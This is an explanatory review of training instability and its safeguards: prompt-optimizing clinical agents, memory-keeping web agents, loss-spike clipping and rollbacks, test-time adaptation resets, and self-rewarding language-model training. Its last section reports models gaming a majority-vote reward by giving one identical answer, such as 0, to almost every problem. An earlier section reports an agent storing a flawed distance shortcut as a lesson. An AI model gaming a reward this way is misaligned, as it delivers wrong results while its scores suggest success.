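A regulator that relies on a handful of test cases can also respond to chance variation. In *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, an open-source program that had very few cases to learn from. Pythia uses a language model to decide whether a doctor's note reports a particular symptom. The model's parameters stay fixed. Pythia instead revises the prompt, the written instructions that the model follows, and each revision serves as an update.

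In each round, Pythia classifies 200 development notes and calculates its sensitivity, the share of true cases it finds, and its specificity, the share of other notes it correctly classifies as negative. It picks a score below target, has the language model explain each error that lowered it, and rewrites the prompt to prevent those errors. The team ran seven rounds for each of three symptoms and checked every version of the prompt on 200 other notes.

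For brain fog, a symptom of Long COVID, sensitivity on those other notes swung between 1.0 and 0.0. Pythia tightened the prompt to raise specificity and missed true cases, then loosened it to recover them and lost too much specificity. In rounds 3 and 6 it found no cases, but its accuracy was still 95% to 97% because only 3% of the notes reported brain fog.

F1 exposes such failures because it ignores the notes that a classifier correctly clears:

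F1 = 2 × (cases found) / (2 × cases found + false alarms + cases missed)

| Symptom | Share of notes | F1, first version | F1, seventh version | F1 with guiding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.75 |

Brain fog lost the most, but shortness of breath, the most common of the three symptoms, lost 45% of its score, while chest pain lost only 17%. These results only partly support Cagan and colleagues' conclusion that scores fall more for rarer symptoms.

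Pythia already had a form of rollback. If F1 on the development notes fell, it returned to the previous prompt and used the failed one as an example of what to avoid. The swings happened anyway. With about six brain fog cases in 200 notes, one case changes sensitivity by 17 percentage points, so a fall in the score is weak evidence that a prompt has become worse.

### How a regulator over-corrects

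A regulator that responds to chance can create instability of its own. Suppose a process is already set correctly and each reading differs from the target only by random noise with variance s². A regulator that shifts the setting by the full size of the last error adds the last reading's noise to the next one:

next error = new noise − last noise

The variance of the errors doubles to 2s². Correcting by half the error each time gives 1.33s², and making no correction gives s², the best result available.

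The team's first attempted remedy was a guiding agent that responded to each reading in much this way. Whenever a round brought no improvement, the agent paused the process and told Pythia to abandon its current approach and try another. If two successive versions are equally good, the later one will fail to score higher at least half the time, so many of these interventions would occur without any real change in quality.

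With the guiding agent, the best F1 for brain fog was 0.47 on the development notes and 0.00 on the other notes. Pythia had found instructions that fitted only the few cases available to it. For the other two symptoms, the guided versions beat the unguided seventh versions, although this compares the best guided round with the last unguided one. The results therefore don't support a general case against guidance.

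Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), the research group's account for general readers, describes swings that intensified under the guiding agent. The group's paper, however, reports that the agent reduced the swings on the development notes but increased overfitting. A weaker correction might reduce the swings, but fixing overfitting requires more cases.

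### Choosing afterwards

The second remedy was a selector, which waited until all seven rounds had finished and then picked the version with the highest F1 on the development notes. It prevented the worst failures. On the other notes, the versions it picked scored 0.25 for brain fog, 0.72 for chest pain and 0.75 for shortness of breath, compared with 0.058, 0.67 and 0.79 for experts' lists of search terms. The brain fog list was very easy to beat because it flagged every note.

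The selector chose the first version for all three symptoms. Pythia would have done just as well if it had stopped after one round, so the experiment shows that the later rounds were not worth using, but it doesn't show that a selector can find a good version among many bad ones. For brain fog, the selector missed the second version, which scored 0.44. That gap may reflect only one more detected case. With six cases and one false alarm, finding two cases gives an F1 of 0.44 and finding one gives 0.25.

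Cagan and colleagues suggest that selection is safer because Pythia wrote the prompts without information about how the selector would score them. This is only partly true, because Pythia's own rollback rule used the same F1 score on the same notes.

Selecting the version with the best score also tends to overstate how good that version is. Suppose seven versions are equally good and each finds any given case half the time, independently of the others. On six development cases, the best of the seven will find 4.6 on average, a sensitivity of 77%, but on new cases it will average only 50%. An unbiased estimate requires testing the chosen version on cases that were not used to select it.

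Massachusetts General Hospital concludes from these results that developers should let a chaotic process run and pick the best outcome instead of steering it. The results cover only three symptoms, one program and one hospital's notes, which is too little to support such general advice.

### Agents that keep written memories

Repeating an experiment or reordering its tasks can change the result. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, measured both effects in web-browsing agents that write down lessons after each task and consult them later. The agents used either Agent Workflow Memory, which stores procedures from successful attempts, or ReasoningBank, which stores more general lessons from successes and failures.

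Results varied more between identical runs with a memory than without one in 17 of 24 comparisons. If increases and decreases were equally likely and the comparisons were independent, 17 or more increases would occur about 3% of the time. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this figure suggests, because the comparisons share baselines and three runs give only a rough measure of spread. On tasks that used the code-hosting site GitLab, for example, the gap between the best and worst of three runs grew from 4.4 to 7.8 percentage points with ReasoningBank.

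On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 browsing tasks, the agent completed 54.8% without memory. ReasoningBank raised this to 56.3% in the benchmark's usual order, which starts with easier tasks, but the gain is small enough to be chance. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks in two different ways, the agent with ReasoningBank completed 49.8% and 50.7%, so the memory had made it worse. But on a similar benchmark with images, ReasoningBank stayed slightly above the baseline in both shuffled orders.

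In one case, a map website sometimes failed to load, so the agent estimated distances with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest path over the surface of a sphere and ignores roads. A few of these estimates happened to count as correct, so the agent stored the flawed method as a useful lesson. The earlier it stored the lesson, the more often it used the method later. A gate that accepted lessons whenever the task succeeded would have accepted this one.

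Ye and colleagues then gave the part of the system that writes the lessons more information, including the scoring criteria and a warning against methods the browser didn't support. In the first shuffled order, the success rate rose from 49.8% to 52.7%, still below that of the agent without a memory. The researchers recommend checking lessons before the agent uses them and making it easy for people to step in. One advantage of written memories over parameters is that a person can read them and delete a single bad entry, though they would also need to delete any later lessons the agent based on it.

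### Fitting the response to the fault

Gating is the best response to a rare, sudden fault, such as one corrupt batch, provided the regulator has a probe it can trust. Throttling is better if there is no probe and the errors are random. It is also better when every update is partly correct, because a gate would discard the correct part along with the errors. Pythia could not throttle in the ordinary sense, because rewriting a prompt involves no learning rate to lower.

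Undoing drift requires returning to a much older state. Or's controller can return only to the last accepted model. After 200 slightly harmful updates, that model is nearly as bad as the current one. A regulator could instead keep states from roughly 1, 2, 4 and 8 updates ago, and so on, doubling the interval each time. About 20 states would cover a million updates. For a network with a billion parameters, each state would take about 12 gigabytes, including the two running averages that Adam stores for each parameter. Developers can also reset a deployed model on a fixed schedule, even when no signal looks bad.

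Choosing afterwards works in development, where a team can discard six of seven versions without affecting anyone else. Ye and colleagues point out that a real deployment happens once and nobody can reverse it. If a hospital had relied on Pythia during those seven rounds, the versions from rounds 3 and 6 would have missed every patient with brain fog before the selector could reject them.

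## What do automatic safeguards achieve in the training of large models?

The networks on which Or tested his controller trained for 250 steps, whereas large language models train for hundreds of thousands of steps on trillions of tokens (word fragments). Several developers of these large models have published detailed records of what went wrong during training. In these records, automatic safeguards prevent or repair certain numerical faults, but engineers set the thresholds and often have to step in.

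A common fault is the loss spike, a sudden jump in a training loss that is otherwise falling. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on a 300-billion-parameter model called Ling, distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which can lower a model's test scores close to chance.

### Clipping gradients and rewinding runs

Gradient clipping, which was missing from Or's experiment, is a simple safeguard against spikes. With a limit of c on the gradient's length, the formula is:

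g(clipped) = g · min(1, c / ‖g‖)

Gradient clipping shrinks any gradient that is longer than a set limit. With a limit of 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its length, and one of length 0.5 stays as it is. Engineers also return training runs to saved states, called checkpoints. When Google trained PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters announced in 2022, the loss spiked roughly 20 times. According to *COPUS* (2026), the engineers went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the data that had triggered it. The engineers who trained another large model, OPT, lowered the learning rate before restarting.

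*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes an automatic version of this rewinding. Every 30 minutes, a monitor checks the last 35 minutes of training losses. If ten losses in a row exceed 0.97 and at least one exceeds 1.2, the monitor restarts the run from the last checkpoint before the spike. These thresholds suited a run whose normal loss was about 0.9. When the team changed the training data partway through, the average loss rose and was still 0.98 at the end. A threshold of 0.97 would no longer separate a spike from normal training, so engineers have to adjust it whenever the normal loss changes.

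The monitor does not prevent spikes, and it may react up to half an hour late. The team looked for an earlier warning in the gradient norm of its largest model, which has 375 billion parameters. Each standard deviation increase in the norm was associated with nearly double the odds of a spike within the next ten steps. Norms from 11 to 100 steps before a spike gave no measurable warning, and the rise in the last ten steps may be the start of the spike itself.

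The largest model had to be rolled back past its latest checkpoint 40 times, 35 of them after a spike. The deepest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, or about 140 billion tokens of training. Gradient clipping was on, with a limit of 1, but it shortened the gradient in only 1.5% of steps in the first phase of training and 0.5% in the second. Four of the five smaller models needed at most 1.2 rollbacks per 100,000 steps, compared with 13.8 for the largest model in its first phase. Some large runs are therefore stable without any special safeguard, so it is hard to tell whether a safeguard made a run stable.

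### When rewinding fails

Late in the first phase, the loss of the largest model jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run restarted from step 199,500, but the loss spiked again at step 199,538 in five of the six attempts that reached it. A rollback to step 196,000 got the run past that point. New spikes appeared later, and the run restarted from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 got it past them. The team sets no limit on such repeats because an engineer can see from them that the checkpoint itself may be bad.

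If the replays used the same batches in the same order, no single batch can explain these spikes, since the model passed the same point without a spike after the deeper rollback. *Every FLOP Counts* likewise attributes spikes to how particular data interact with the optimizer's state. For this reason, when Ling's developers detect a spike, they skip the update and mix its data randomly into later batches, when the optimizer will be in a different state.

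Researchers still disagree about what causes spikes in large runs, or don't know. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists several candidates and demonstrates one with a model of two weights whose product should equal a target. At a learning rate of 0.95, the loss rises tenfold within two steps, then falls as the weights settle where the curvature is 2.01, just under the stability limit of 2/0.95 = 2.11. The spike moves the model to a flatter region where the learning rate is safe. A regulator that undid the spike would return the weights to the steep region, and the same spike would follow. Rewinding could keep a run stuck in this way, though nobody has shown that this happened in the K2-Horizon run.

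### Adam's out-of-date average

Wortsman and colleagues (2023), in *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models*, traced loss spikes to a specific fault in Adam. Adam divides each parameter's step by the square root of a running average, u:

u(new) = β₂ · u(old) + (1 − β₂) · g²

A common setting is β₂ = 0.999, which makes u reflect roughly the last thousand steps. Suppose a parameter's gradient has been 0.01 for a long time and suddenly becomes 1. The average rises slowly, so Adam divides by a number that is much too small. With Adam's usual settings, the first update is about 3.3 times the normal size. If the gradient stays at 1, the updates grow to more than 6 times the normal size before the average catches up.

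The team's signal compares the current squared gradients with the average, over all the parameters in a layer:

RMS = √( mean of g² / u )

The ratio is close to 1 when the average is up to date, and it reaches 30 in the example. The team trained models that match images with captions and tracked this ratio in the first layer, which turns patches of an image into vectors. Across two model sizes, 27 of 30 loss spikes came one to eight steps after the ratio reached 2.3 or more. (The paper's main text gives 28, but its detailed counts add up to 27.) The team estimates that a loss spike would follow that closely by chance only about 1% of the time. It chose its definitions of spikes in the loss and in the ratio by checking them against the curves, so the match might be less close in new runs.

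Most of the warnings were false. In the larger model the ratio spiked 76 times, and only 14 loss spikes followed, so about four warnings in five came to nothing. That would be a serious problem for a regulator that stopped training at each warning. Wortsman and colleagues instead adopted a rule from an older optimizer, AdaFactor, that merely throttles the affected layer:

α = α₀ / max(1, RMS)

Here α₀ is the scheduled learning rate. In the example, the rule shrinks the first update from 3.3 times the normal size to about a ninth of it. The rule doesn't need to predict anything, because it acts before the oversized update reaches the parameters. It starts to act at 1, and the cut-off of 2.3 was used only to count spikes.

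This method, called update clipping, removed the instability in the largest model. Gradient clipping with a limit of 1 did too, but update clipping gave better accuracy on a standard image-recognition test. Lowering β₂ also prevented spikes, though learning slowed if β₂ was too low. All the runs lasted only 20,000 steps because the team wanted to study instability rather than final performance. They are good evidence that update clipping fixes this fault, but weaker evidence of how much it would improve a finished model.

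*COPUS* reports spikes from the same lag in language models, just after increases in the batch size. Those spikes passed within a few steps without intervention. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports spikes in a family of chemistry models, where the loss sometimes never recovered. A much lower learning rate prevented the spikes but left the final loss higher. The chemistry models' spikes also came sooner with smaller batches, whereas Wortsman and colleagues saw more spikes with larger ones, so the two teams' spikes may have had different causes.

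### QK-Clip and runaway attention

Language models use a mechanism called attention to determine how much each token draws on the others. Each model has many attention heads that work in parallel. A head computes a query vector q for one token and a key vector k for another, and scores the pair with an attention logit:

logit = q · k / √d

where d is the length of the vectors. The head then turns its logits into weights by exponentiating them, so a token whose logit is 10 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times as much weight. If the logits grow into the thousands, nearly all the weight can fall on a single token, and a small change in the parameters can move it to a different one.

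*Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a safeguard against this growth. (Kimi K2 is unrelated to K2-Horizon.) Moonshot trained the model with the optimizer Muon. Models learn more from the same amount of data with Muon than with Adam, but runaway logits were also more common with Muon in the company's experiments. In a test model with 53 billion parameters, the largest logit quickly passed 1,000, a level that Moonshot says usually leads to instability.

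The safeguard, QK-Clip, checks the largest logit S in each head after every update. If S is above 100, it shrinks the weights that produce the queries and keys:

γ = min(1, 100 / S)

W_q(new) = √γ · W_q(old)

W_k(new) = √γ · W_k(old)

If S is 144, each set of weights is multiplied by 0.83. The logit is a product of the two, so it is multiplied by 0.83² = 0.69, which brings it back to 100. (Kimi K2's type of attention requires a slightly different division between the weights.) The weights of other heads don't change. Moonshot doesn't report how many steps of lead time this gives, but the threshold is a tenth of the level at which it expects trouble.

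Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. In the first 70,000 steps, its safeguard clipped 12.7% of the attention heads at least once. After that, every head's logits fell below 100 and the safeguard stayed inactive, and no engineer had to adjust the threshold during training.

Moonshot didn't train a second full-sized model without QK-Clip, which would have been extremely expensive. Its comparison run used a model with 3 billion parameters and a stricter threshold of 30, and clipping made almost no difference to the loss. That result shows clipping does little harm, but not how many spikes the large model would have had without it. The evidence for a benefit is that the logits stayed at 100 in the large run and passed 1,000 in the unclipped 53-billion-parameter run.

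The count of zero spikes also depends on how a spike is defined. Moonshot based its count on a plot of the loss at every step, leaving out the very beginning of training. The K2-Horizon team counted a jump from 0.89 to 1.07 as a spike because it was large compared with the usual fluctuations. *EnergyCal* (2026), which tests a newer way to reduce spikes in Muon training, requires a loss at least 0.5 above the running median, so that jump would have had to reach 1.39 to count.

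An independent test suggests that the threshold of 100 does not suit every model. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) describes further training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished model. The model's largest logit was already about 4,800, and 26 to 28 of its heads had logits above 100 although nothing was wrong with them. QK-Clip with Moonshot's threshold would have shrunk the largest logit to about a fiftieth of its value at the first update. The researchers instead set a separate limit for each head, 10% above its largest logit in the first ten steps, and the logits didn't grow enough to need clipping.

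Clipping also had a side effect in that experiment. The team's training method compares the model with a second copy, the teacher, and each clip changed only the model's weights. This added a difference between the two that did not come from learning. The team could remove it by applying every clip to both copies.

Some developers design their models to prevent runaway logits by normalising the queries and keys so that they can't grow. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) ruled out runaway logits in a one-layer model with normalised attention. Moonshot couldn't use this method in Kimi K2 because the model saves memory by never fully computing its keys when it generates text.

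### Instability in reinforcement learning

After a language model has learned from text, developers often train it further by reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. PPO's self-adjusting penalty on policy change is one possible safeguard at this stage, but developers don't always use it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), who are not the group behind the trust variables, set the penalty to zero in *Beyond Precision*. They relied on a fixed band like PPO's, but from 0.8 to 1.28. The higher upper limit makes it easier for unlikely tokens to become more common, which helps slow the loss of entropy.

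Developers also respond to entropy collapse by hand, without an automatic regulator. The K2-Horizon team saw entropy collapse while training its smallest model on mathematics problems, so it began alternating between mathematics and programming.

*Beyond Precision* deals with a subtler fault, the mismatch between training and inference. To save time, developers use one program to generate answers and another to compute the updates. Both use the same parameters, but they add numbers in a different order, and computers round after each step. A computer that kept only three significant digits would get 1,000 for 1,000 + 4 + 4 if it added from left to right, but 1,010 if it added the two fours first. The two programs therefore assign slightly different probabilities to the same answer, so the updates are based on answers from a policy slightly different from the one being trained.

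Long answers make the mismatch worse. If one program made every token's probability 0.1% too high, the probability of a 1,000-token answer would be 2.7 times its correct value, and that of a 3,000-token answer 20 times. Real rounding errors partly cancel, but the team proves that the upper limit on the resulting gradient error grows with the square of the answer's length.

The standard remedy, importance sampling, weights each answer or token by the ratio of its two probabilities. Because the ratio can become huge, developers cap it or discard the extreme cases. In the team's tests, most versions only delayed the collapse and made it more complete. Only one version, which caps the ratio for each token, prevented it. Switching to a number format with finer rounding didn't help.

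### Cutting the learning rate after a surge in length

The measured mismatch rose at about the same time as accuracy collapsed, so it gave no useful warning. The average answer length did give useful warning. In a 4-billion-parameter model, it jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 near step 110, roughly 190 steps before the collapse. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the jump came near step 90.

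The safeguard halves the learning rate at regular intervals until the rate reaches a tenth of its starting value. The team recommends an interval of about 1.8 times the number of steps before the surge. Each halving also halves the expected progress per update, but it cuts the damage from random gradient errors to a quarter, because that damage grows with the square of the rate.

For the smaller model, the team tried intervals of 125, 204 and 250 steps. The first two kept training stable, and 204 gave slightly better results. With 250, the first cut to the learning rate came about 50 steps before the expected collapse, too late to prevent it. For the larger model, 160 worked best of the three intervals tried, while accuracy on a mathematics test declined with 204. The best schedules trained more stably and reached a higher peak accuracy than runs at a constant learning rate. They also stabilised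 a run in which importance sampling had failed.

The method is only partly automatic. The published algorithm takes the interval as an input, and the researchers chose it after seeing when the surge came and comparing several values. They derived the factor of 1.8 from the same two models they used to test it. Both models collapsed without the method, so the experiments can't show how often answers become longer in a run that would have stayed stable. A model may write longer answers because it has learned to reason more carefully, and a cut would then slow useful learning.

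The cuts might also delay a collapse without preventing it. In the experiments by Song and colleagues, collapse came when the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates reached a fixed total. If the same were true here, the constant-rate run would have reached that total at step 300, and the run with an interval of 204 would reach it near step 396. Researchers could test whether the cuts prevent collapse or only delay it by training well beyond step 396.

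### Why these successes are narrow

QK-Clip and update clipping work because engineers had already traced the instability to one quantity in one part of the model. A logit in the thousands is itself the fault, so limiting it removes the fault. Finding the right place to measure took research. When Wortsman and colleagues measured the ratio used in update clipping in a randomly chosen middle layer, it predicted none of the loss spikes.

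A mistaken correction also does little harm when it is small and brief. An unnecessary clip slows one layer's learning for one step, whereas an unnecessary rollback can discard training on billions of tokens, and an unnecessary freeze could stop a deployed system from learning for days.

None of these signals shows whether the model is learning the right things. About 20,000 steps into one stage of training, K2-Horizon's 3.7-billion-parameter model dropped roughly 28 percentage points on a test of general knowledge and reasoning and 15 on school mathematics, with no spike in the loss. The scores had recovered by the next test, and the team doesn't explain the drop. A monitor that tracked only the loss would have missed it. A regulator based on test scores might have done more harm than good by rolling the model back, since it recovered by itself.

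*EnergyCal* notes that its spike detector can miss a loss that rises and stays high, because the running median rises too. The paper therefore also reports the highest loss after the start of training and the final loss on data the model hasn't seen. Or's controller has a similar weakness.

### Can a suppressed spike hide a fault?

Bad data causes some loss spikes. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early spikes in a language model to stretches of data with very little variety, such as passages that repeat a single token. A safeguard that suppressed the spikes would have kept the loss smooth but left the faulty passages in the data. Ling's method would have mixed them into later batches, which might have made them less harmful but would also have made them harder to find.

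The Mellum team also saw the loss drop sharply 16 times in each phase of training. Its software had sorted the texts so that identical copies were together, at about the same position in each of the 16 parts of the data. A safeguard that reacts only to high losses would not have responded to these drops. The team identified the duplicates but kept them because removing them from the prepared data would have been difficult.

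Other spikes, such as those in the chemistry models, could not be traced to particular examples and returned when the data was shuffled differently. A spike is a good reason to inspect the data and the code, but it doesn't prove that either is faulty.

Engineers can suppress spikes and still investigate them if the safeguard records what it does. A useful log would include the batch, the layer, the size of the correction and the loss before and after it. If most corrections involved text from one website, engineers could inspect that text. If the corrections involved the same attention head regardless of the data, the optimizer or the model's design would be the more likely cause.

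## Can a deployed model that keeps learning prevent its own collapse?

Engineers training a large model can rewind the run when something goes wrong, but a deployed model that keeps learning may have no engineer watching it and no correct answers to compare its outputs with. In test-time adaptation, a model updates itself on the unlabelled inputs it receives in use, such as photographs that look unlike its training data because of fog or a dirty lens. Such models often collapse. Several safeguards make collapse rarer, but for years none of them clearly beat restoring the original model at regular intervals.

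### How growing confidence leads to collapse

Tent, a widely used method, updates an image classifier to lower the entropy of its predictions, which makes the model more confident in the answers it already gives. This helps if those answers are mostly right, but a model can also reach low entropy by giving every input the same label.

Suppose the maintenance robot has a camera that classifies pumps as sound or leaking. It computes a score z and turns it into a probability:

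z = w · x + b

P(sound) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The input x is 0.5 for a sound pump and −0.5 for a leaking one. With w = 2 and b = 0, the model is right about both pumps with 73% confidence, and its average entropy is 0.58. Raising w to 10 makes it more than 99% confident and still right, with an average entropy of 0.04. Raising b to 6 instead makes it more than 99% confident that both pumps are sound. This collapsed model has an average entropy of 0.02, so it scores better than the correct one when learning is guided by minimizing entropy.

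An ordinary run of data can push the model that way. If the robot sees only sound pumps for a while, each update raises both w and b, and a leaking pump's score rises 0.6 times as much as a sound pump's. Once the model is about 94% confident about sound pumps, it also starts to label leaking pumps as sound, and every leaking pump it sees after that strengthens the mistake.

In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) saw this collapse when they sorted corrupted test photographs by class. A standard network classified 18.0% of them correctly without adaptation and 2.1% with the adaptation method Tent. Batch normalisation was part of the cause. It rescales each batch by the batch's own mean and variance, and these are distorted when the images are similar. Networks without batch normalisation were more stable, but under heavy noise one still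 ended up giving every image the same label. Its gradient norm jumped as the collapse began and then fell almost to zero.

### SAR: filter, flatten, reset

Niu and colleagues combined three safeguards in a method called SAR. The first skips any image whose prediction has an entropy above 2.76, which is 40% of the maximum for 1,000 classes. They wanted to exclude images with large gradients, but gradient sizes vary so much between models and types of corruption that they could not find a general threshold. Entropy has a fixed range, and filtering by it removes many of the same images. They had similar trouble choosing a limit for gradient clipping. In their tests, a tight limit left the model barely better than an unadapted one, and a looser limit did not prevent collapse.

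Some confident predictions also produce large gradients, and the filter lets them through. The second safeguard therefore looks for parameters θ at which the entropy E stays low even after a small change ε:

minimise over θ: max E(θ + ε), with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

At such a flat minimum, one bad update does less harm.

The third safeguard restores the original parameters when a moving average of entropy falls below a small threshold. The updates are meant to lower entropy, so this reset happens when they have lowered it too far.

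With images sorted by class, a vision transformer that learned by plain entropy minimisation averaged 47.6% accuracy over 15 types of corruption. Adding the filter raised that to 53.1%, the search for flat minima to 54.5%, and the reset to 58.2%. The reset increased accuracy from about 20% to nearly 50% on two types, snow and frost, and changed nothing on the other 13. On a second network, it made no difference to the average. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), an extended version of the work, reports that the reset added only 0.7 points when the transformer received images one at a time. The reset seems to be an emergency measure that a well-filtered model seldom needs.

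### RDumb: a reset on a timer

Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, suspected that existing tests were too short to reveal collapse. They built a stream of 7.5 million images, ten times as long as the usual one, in which one corruption fades out as another fades in. They measured the difficulty of each mixture beforehand and chose paths that kept an unadapted network's accuracy roughly constant, at about 34%, 17% or 2%. A fall in an adapting network's accuracy therefore comes from the adaptation, not from harder images. They made 27 streams in total, using three speeds and three orders of corruption at each accuracy level.

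Their own method used ETA, an existing method that skips uncertain and repetitive images, and restored the original model every 1,000 updates. They counted a method as collapsed if it did worse than a model that never adapted.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA, which restores a random 0.1% of weights at each update | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
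| ETA | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA, which is ETA with a pull towards the original weights | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb, which is ETA with a reset every 1,000 updates | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

On the easy and hard streams, RDumb's lead over EATA is no larger than the variation between runs. But with a vision transformer, EATA collapsed on the medium streams. Its accuracy fell to 38.5%, compared with 42.0% without adaptation and 50.2% for RDumb.

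The timer works because ETA learns quickly and decays slowly. It reaches its best accuracy on a new corruption after about 200 updates, so resetting it every 1,000 loses little accuracy. The exact interval hardly matters. On separate corruptions used for tuning, accuracy was 46.0% with an interval of 500 updates, 46.7% with 1,000 and 46.4% with 2,000. Press and colleagues also tested whether the size of the weights could signal collapse. The weights do grow under entropy minimisation, but they grew rapidly only after accuracy had collapsed.

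### Does a signal choose better moments than a timer?

SAR was not in that comparison, but Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) later tested it on the same benchmark in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*. It scored 37.9%, 22.3% and 2.0% on the three levels, avoiding collapse but coming far behind RDumb. The test put SAR at a disadvantage because the network used batch normalisation, which Niu and colleagues advise against.

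Lim and her co-authors propose a better signal than SAR's. They average the model's scores over a batch, turn that average into probabilities, and then compute the entropy. In a batch with equal numbers of sound and leaking pumps, the confident and correct model gives scores of 5 and −5, which average 0, so the entropy is 0.69. The collapsed model gives 7 and 5, which average 6, so the entropy is 0.02. The signal therefore separates two models whose individual predictions all have low entropy. It can still raise a false alarm when nearly every pump in a batch is sound, so the regulator compares each reading with a moving average of earlier ones. When the alarm goes off, the regulator restores only the layers nearest the output, and it restores more of them the further the reading is from normal.

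Added to ROID, a strong existing method, the full system scored 22.2% on the hard streams, against 15.4% with RDumb's timer and 12.5% with no resets. This is the best evidence so far that a signal can beat a timer. However, the new system changes both when the model resets and how much it resets, and the paper's tests on one stream per level allow a rough separation of the two:

| When the model resets | What it restores | Average accuracy |
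|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 33.9% |
| Every 1,000 updates (RDumb) | All adapted parameters | 35.4% |
| On the signal | All adapted parameters | 35.4% |
| Every 20,000 updates | Last layers only | 35.9% |
| On the signal | Last layers only | 38.3% |

With full resets, the signal did no better than the timer, even though the version using the signal also had a mechanism for recovering lost knowledge. The signal did better only with partial resets, where it was compared with a timer with an interval 20 times longer than RDumb's. A timer that made partial resets more often might have eliminated some of the difference.

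Other figures in the paper also suggest that gentler resets matter more than well-timed ones. About 40% of RDumb's resets lowered accuracy over the next ten batches, by 11.6 points on average. When the signal triggered the resets, 38% lowered accuracy, but by only 2.5 points on average. When Lim and colleagues made the alarm more sensitive, so that it reset a healthy model more often, accuracy rose.

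The timer has a weakness when conditions change irregularly. In one test, each corruption lasted for a random 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 batches. On a hard stream in that test, RDumb's timer reduced ROID's accuracy from 16.5% to 16.0%, while the signal raised it to 21.6%. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) also argues that no single interval will suit every case, and that a deployed model should not lose accuracy at every reset.

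*RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) keeps full resets and mainly changes their timing. The regulator resets the model when prediction entropy is more than 2.5 standard deviations above or below its recent average. Over nine medium streams of a million images, it scored 44.2% against 41.6% for the timer. About three quarters of the gain came where corruptions changed fastest (43.1% against 37.4%). At the slowest speed, the difference was half a percentage point. Mishra appears to have tuned the threshold on the same benchmark while leaving the timer at 1,000, which favours the entropy signal. Moving the parameters only halfway back to their original values did no better than the timer. Partial resets were what made Lim's method work, so it probably matters which parameters a regulator restores.

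Rankings also depend on the benchmark. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) reports that its method, PeTTA, beat RDumb at every reset interval tested on four datasets. On the medium streams in Lim's tests, PeTTA scored 22.6%, and ETA with a timer scored 39.4%.

### Language models that reward their own majority vote

A language model can learn from its own answers in a similar way. *TTRL* (2025) has the model answer each question 64 times, treats the most common answer as correct, and rewards the answers that match it. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) tried this kind of training on a 7-billion-parameter model, using three sets of mathematics problems. At its best, the model scored about twice as high on other tests as it had before training. On two of the sets, it matched a model trained with the correct answers.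 On the third and largest, with about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed.

After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a stranger example, in which a model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel, and it earned the full reward both times because all its attempts gave the same answer.

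He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show why agreement grows whether or not the answer is right. If the majority answer has probability p, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its previous policy, a complete optimisation step would change p to:

p(new) = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

If e^(1/β) is 2, an answer's probability rises from 40% to 57%, 73%, 84% and 91% in four steps. Real updates move only part of the way at each step. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) likewise proves that the favoured answer's probability approaches 1 even if that answer is wrong.

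This alone doesn't explain the collapse. If each problem kept its own first majority answer, the model would become as accurate as its original majority vote, which is usually an improvement. The problems must also affect one another, and *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* finds that they do, through changes that favour the same answer across many problems, much as b does for the robot's camera. The collapse grew worse with more training problems. Removing this shared direction of change prevented it in one set of experiments, but in a larger test the instability moved to another shared direction.

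He et al. tested five rewards that a model can compute from its own outputs, tuning each one separately. Nearly every setting produced early gains followed by decline. Even the most stable lasted only about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the data. Training on small sets of problems did not cause collapse, so brief training on a narrow task may be safe.

### Warnings before the collapse

The internal signals in these runs gave little usable warning of collapse. In the runs by Shafayat and colleagues, the model's reward and its divergence from the original model both jumped, but only as accuracy began to fall. In runs by He and colleagues, entropy fell faster when rewards were based on majority voting than when they were based on correct answers, but it also fell while the model was improving. After collapse, the model in the Shafayat runs produced random text with high entropy, so an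 alarm for low entropy might have missed that failure.

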